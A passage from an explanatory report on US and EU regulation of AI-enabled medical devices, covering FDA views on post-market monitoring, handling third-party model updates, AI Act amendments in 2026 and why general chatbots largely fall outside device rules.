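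The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, strongly supports this, while Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. Monitoring can catch problems nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor substitute for a large dosing test because, as with Utah's pilots, checking a small sample is likely to miss rare errors.

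Many medical products run on another company's model, which that company may update at any time. The device maker has to evaluate the finished product, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the FDA has asked how makers can detect and respond to such updates. The simplest protection is a contract that keeps the product on one version of the model until the maker has tested the next.

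In the European Union, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which include AI safety components of products, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The act as adopted in 2024 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but generally not for changes the provider had planned for in the first assessment. This is similar to the American approach.

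The EU Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Wery (2026) writes in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that they postpone some requirements and remove some double regulation. Manufacturers therefore need to check the amended text before relying on the 2024 version. A separate reform of the medical device rules has reached the European Parliament but isn't yet law.

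General chatbots mostly fall outside the medical device rules because their makers don't offer them for a specific medical purpose. In the US, Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although Innolitics says the FDA cleared a narrow, clinician-supervised product from UpDoc in December 2025. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models but doesn't require a medical test before each update. A clinic whose staff or patients use a general chatbot therefore can't assume that anyone has checked the chatbot's drug knowledge since the last update, and would have to test it with its own questions.
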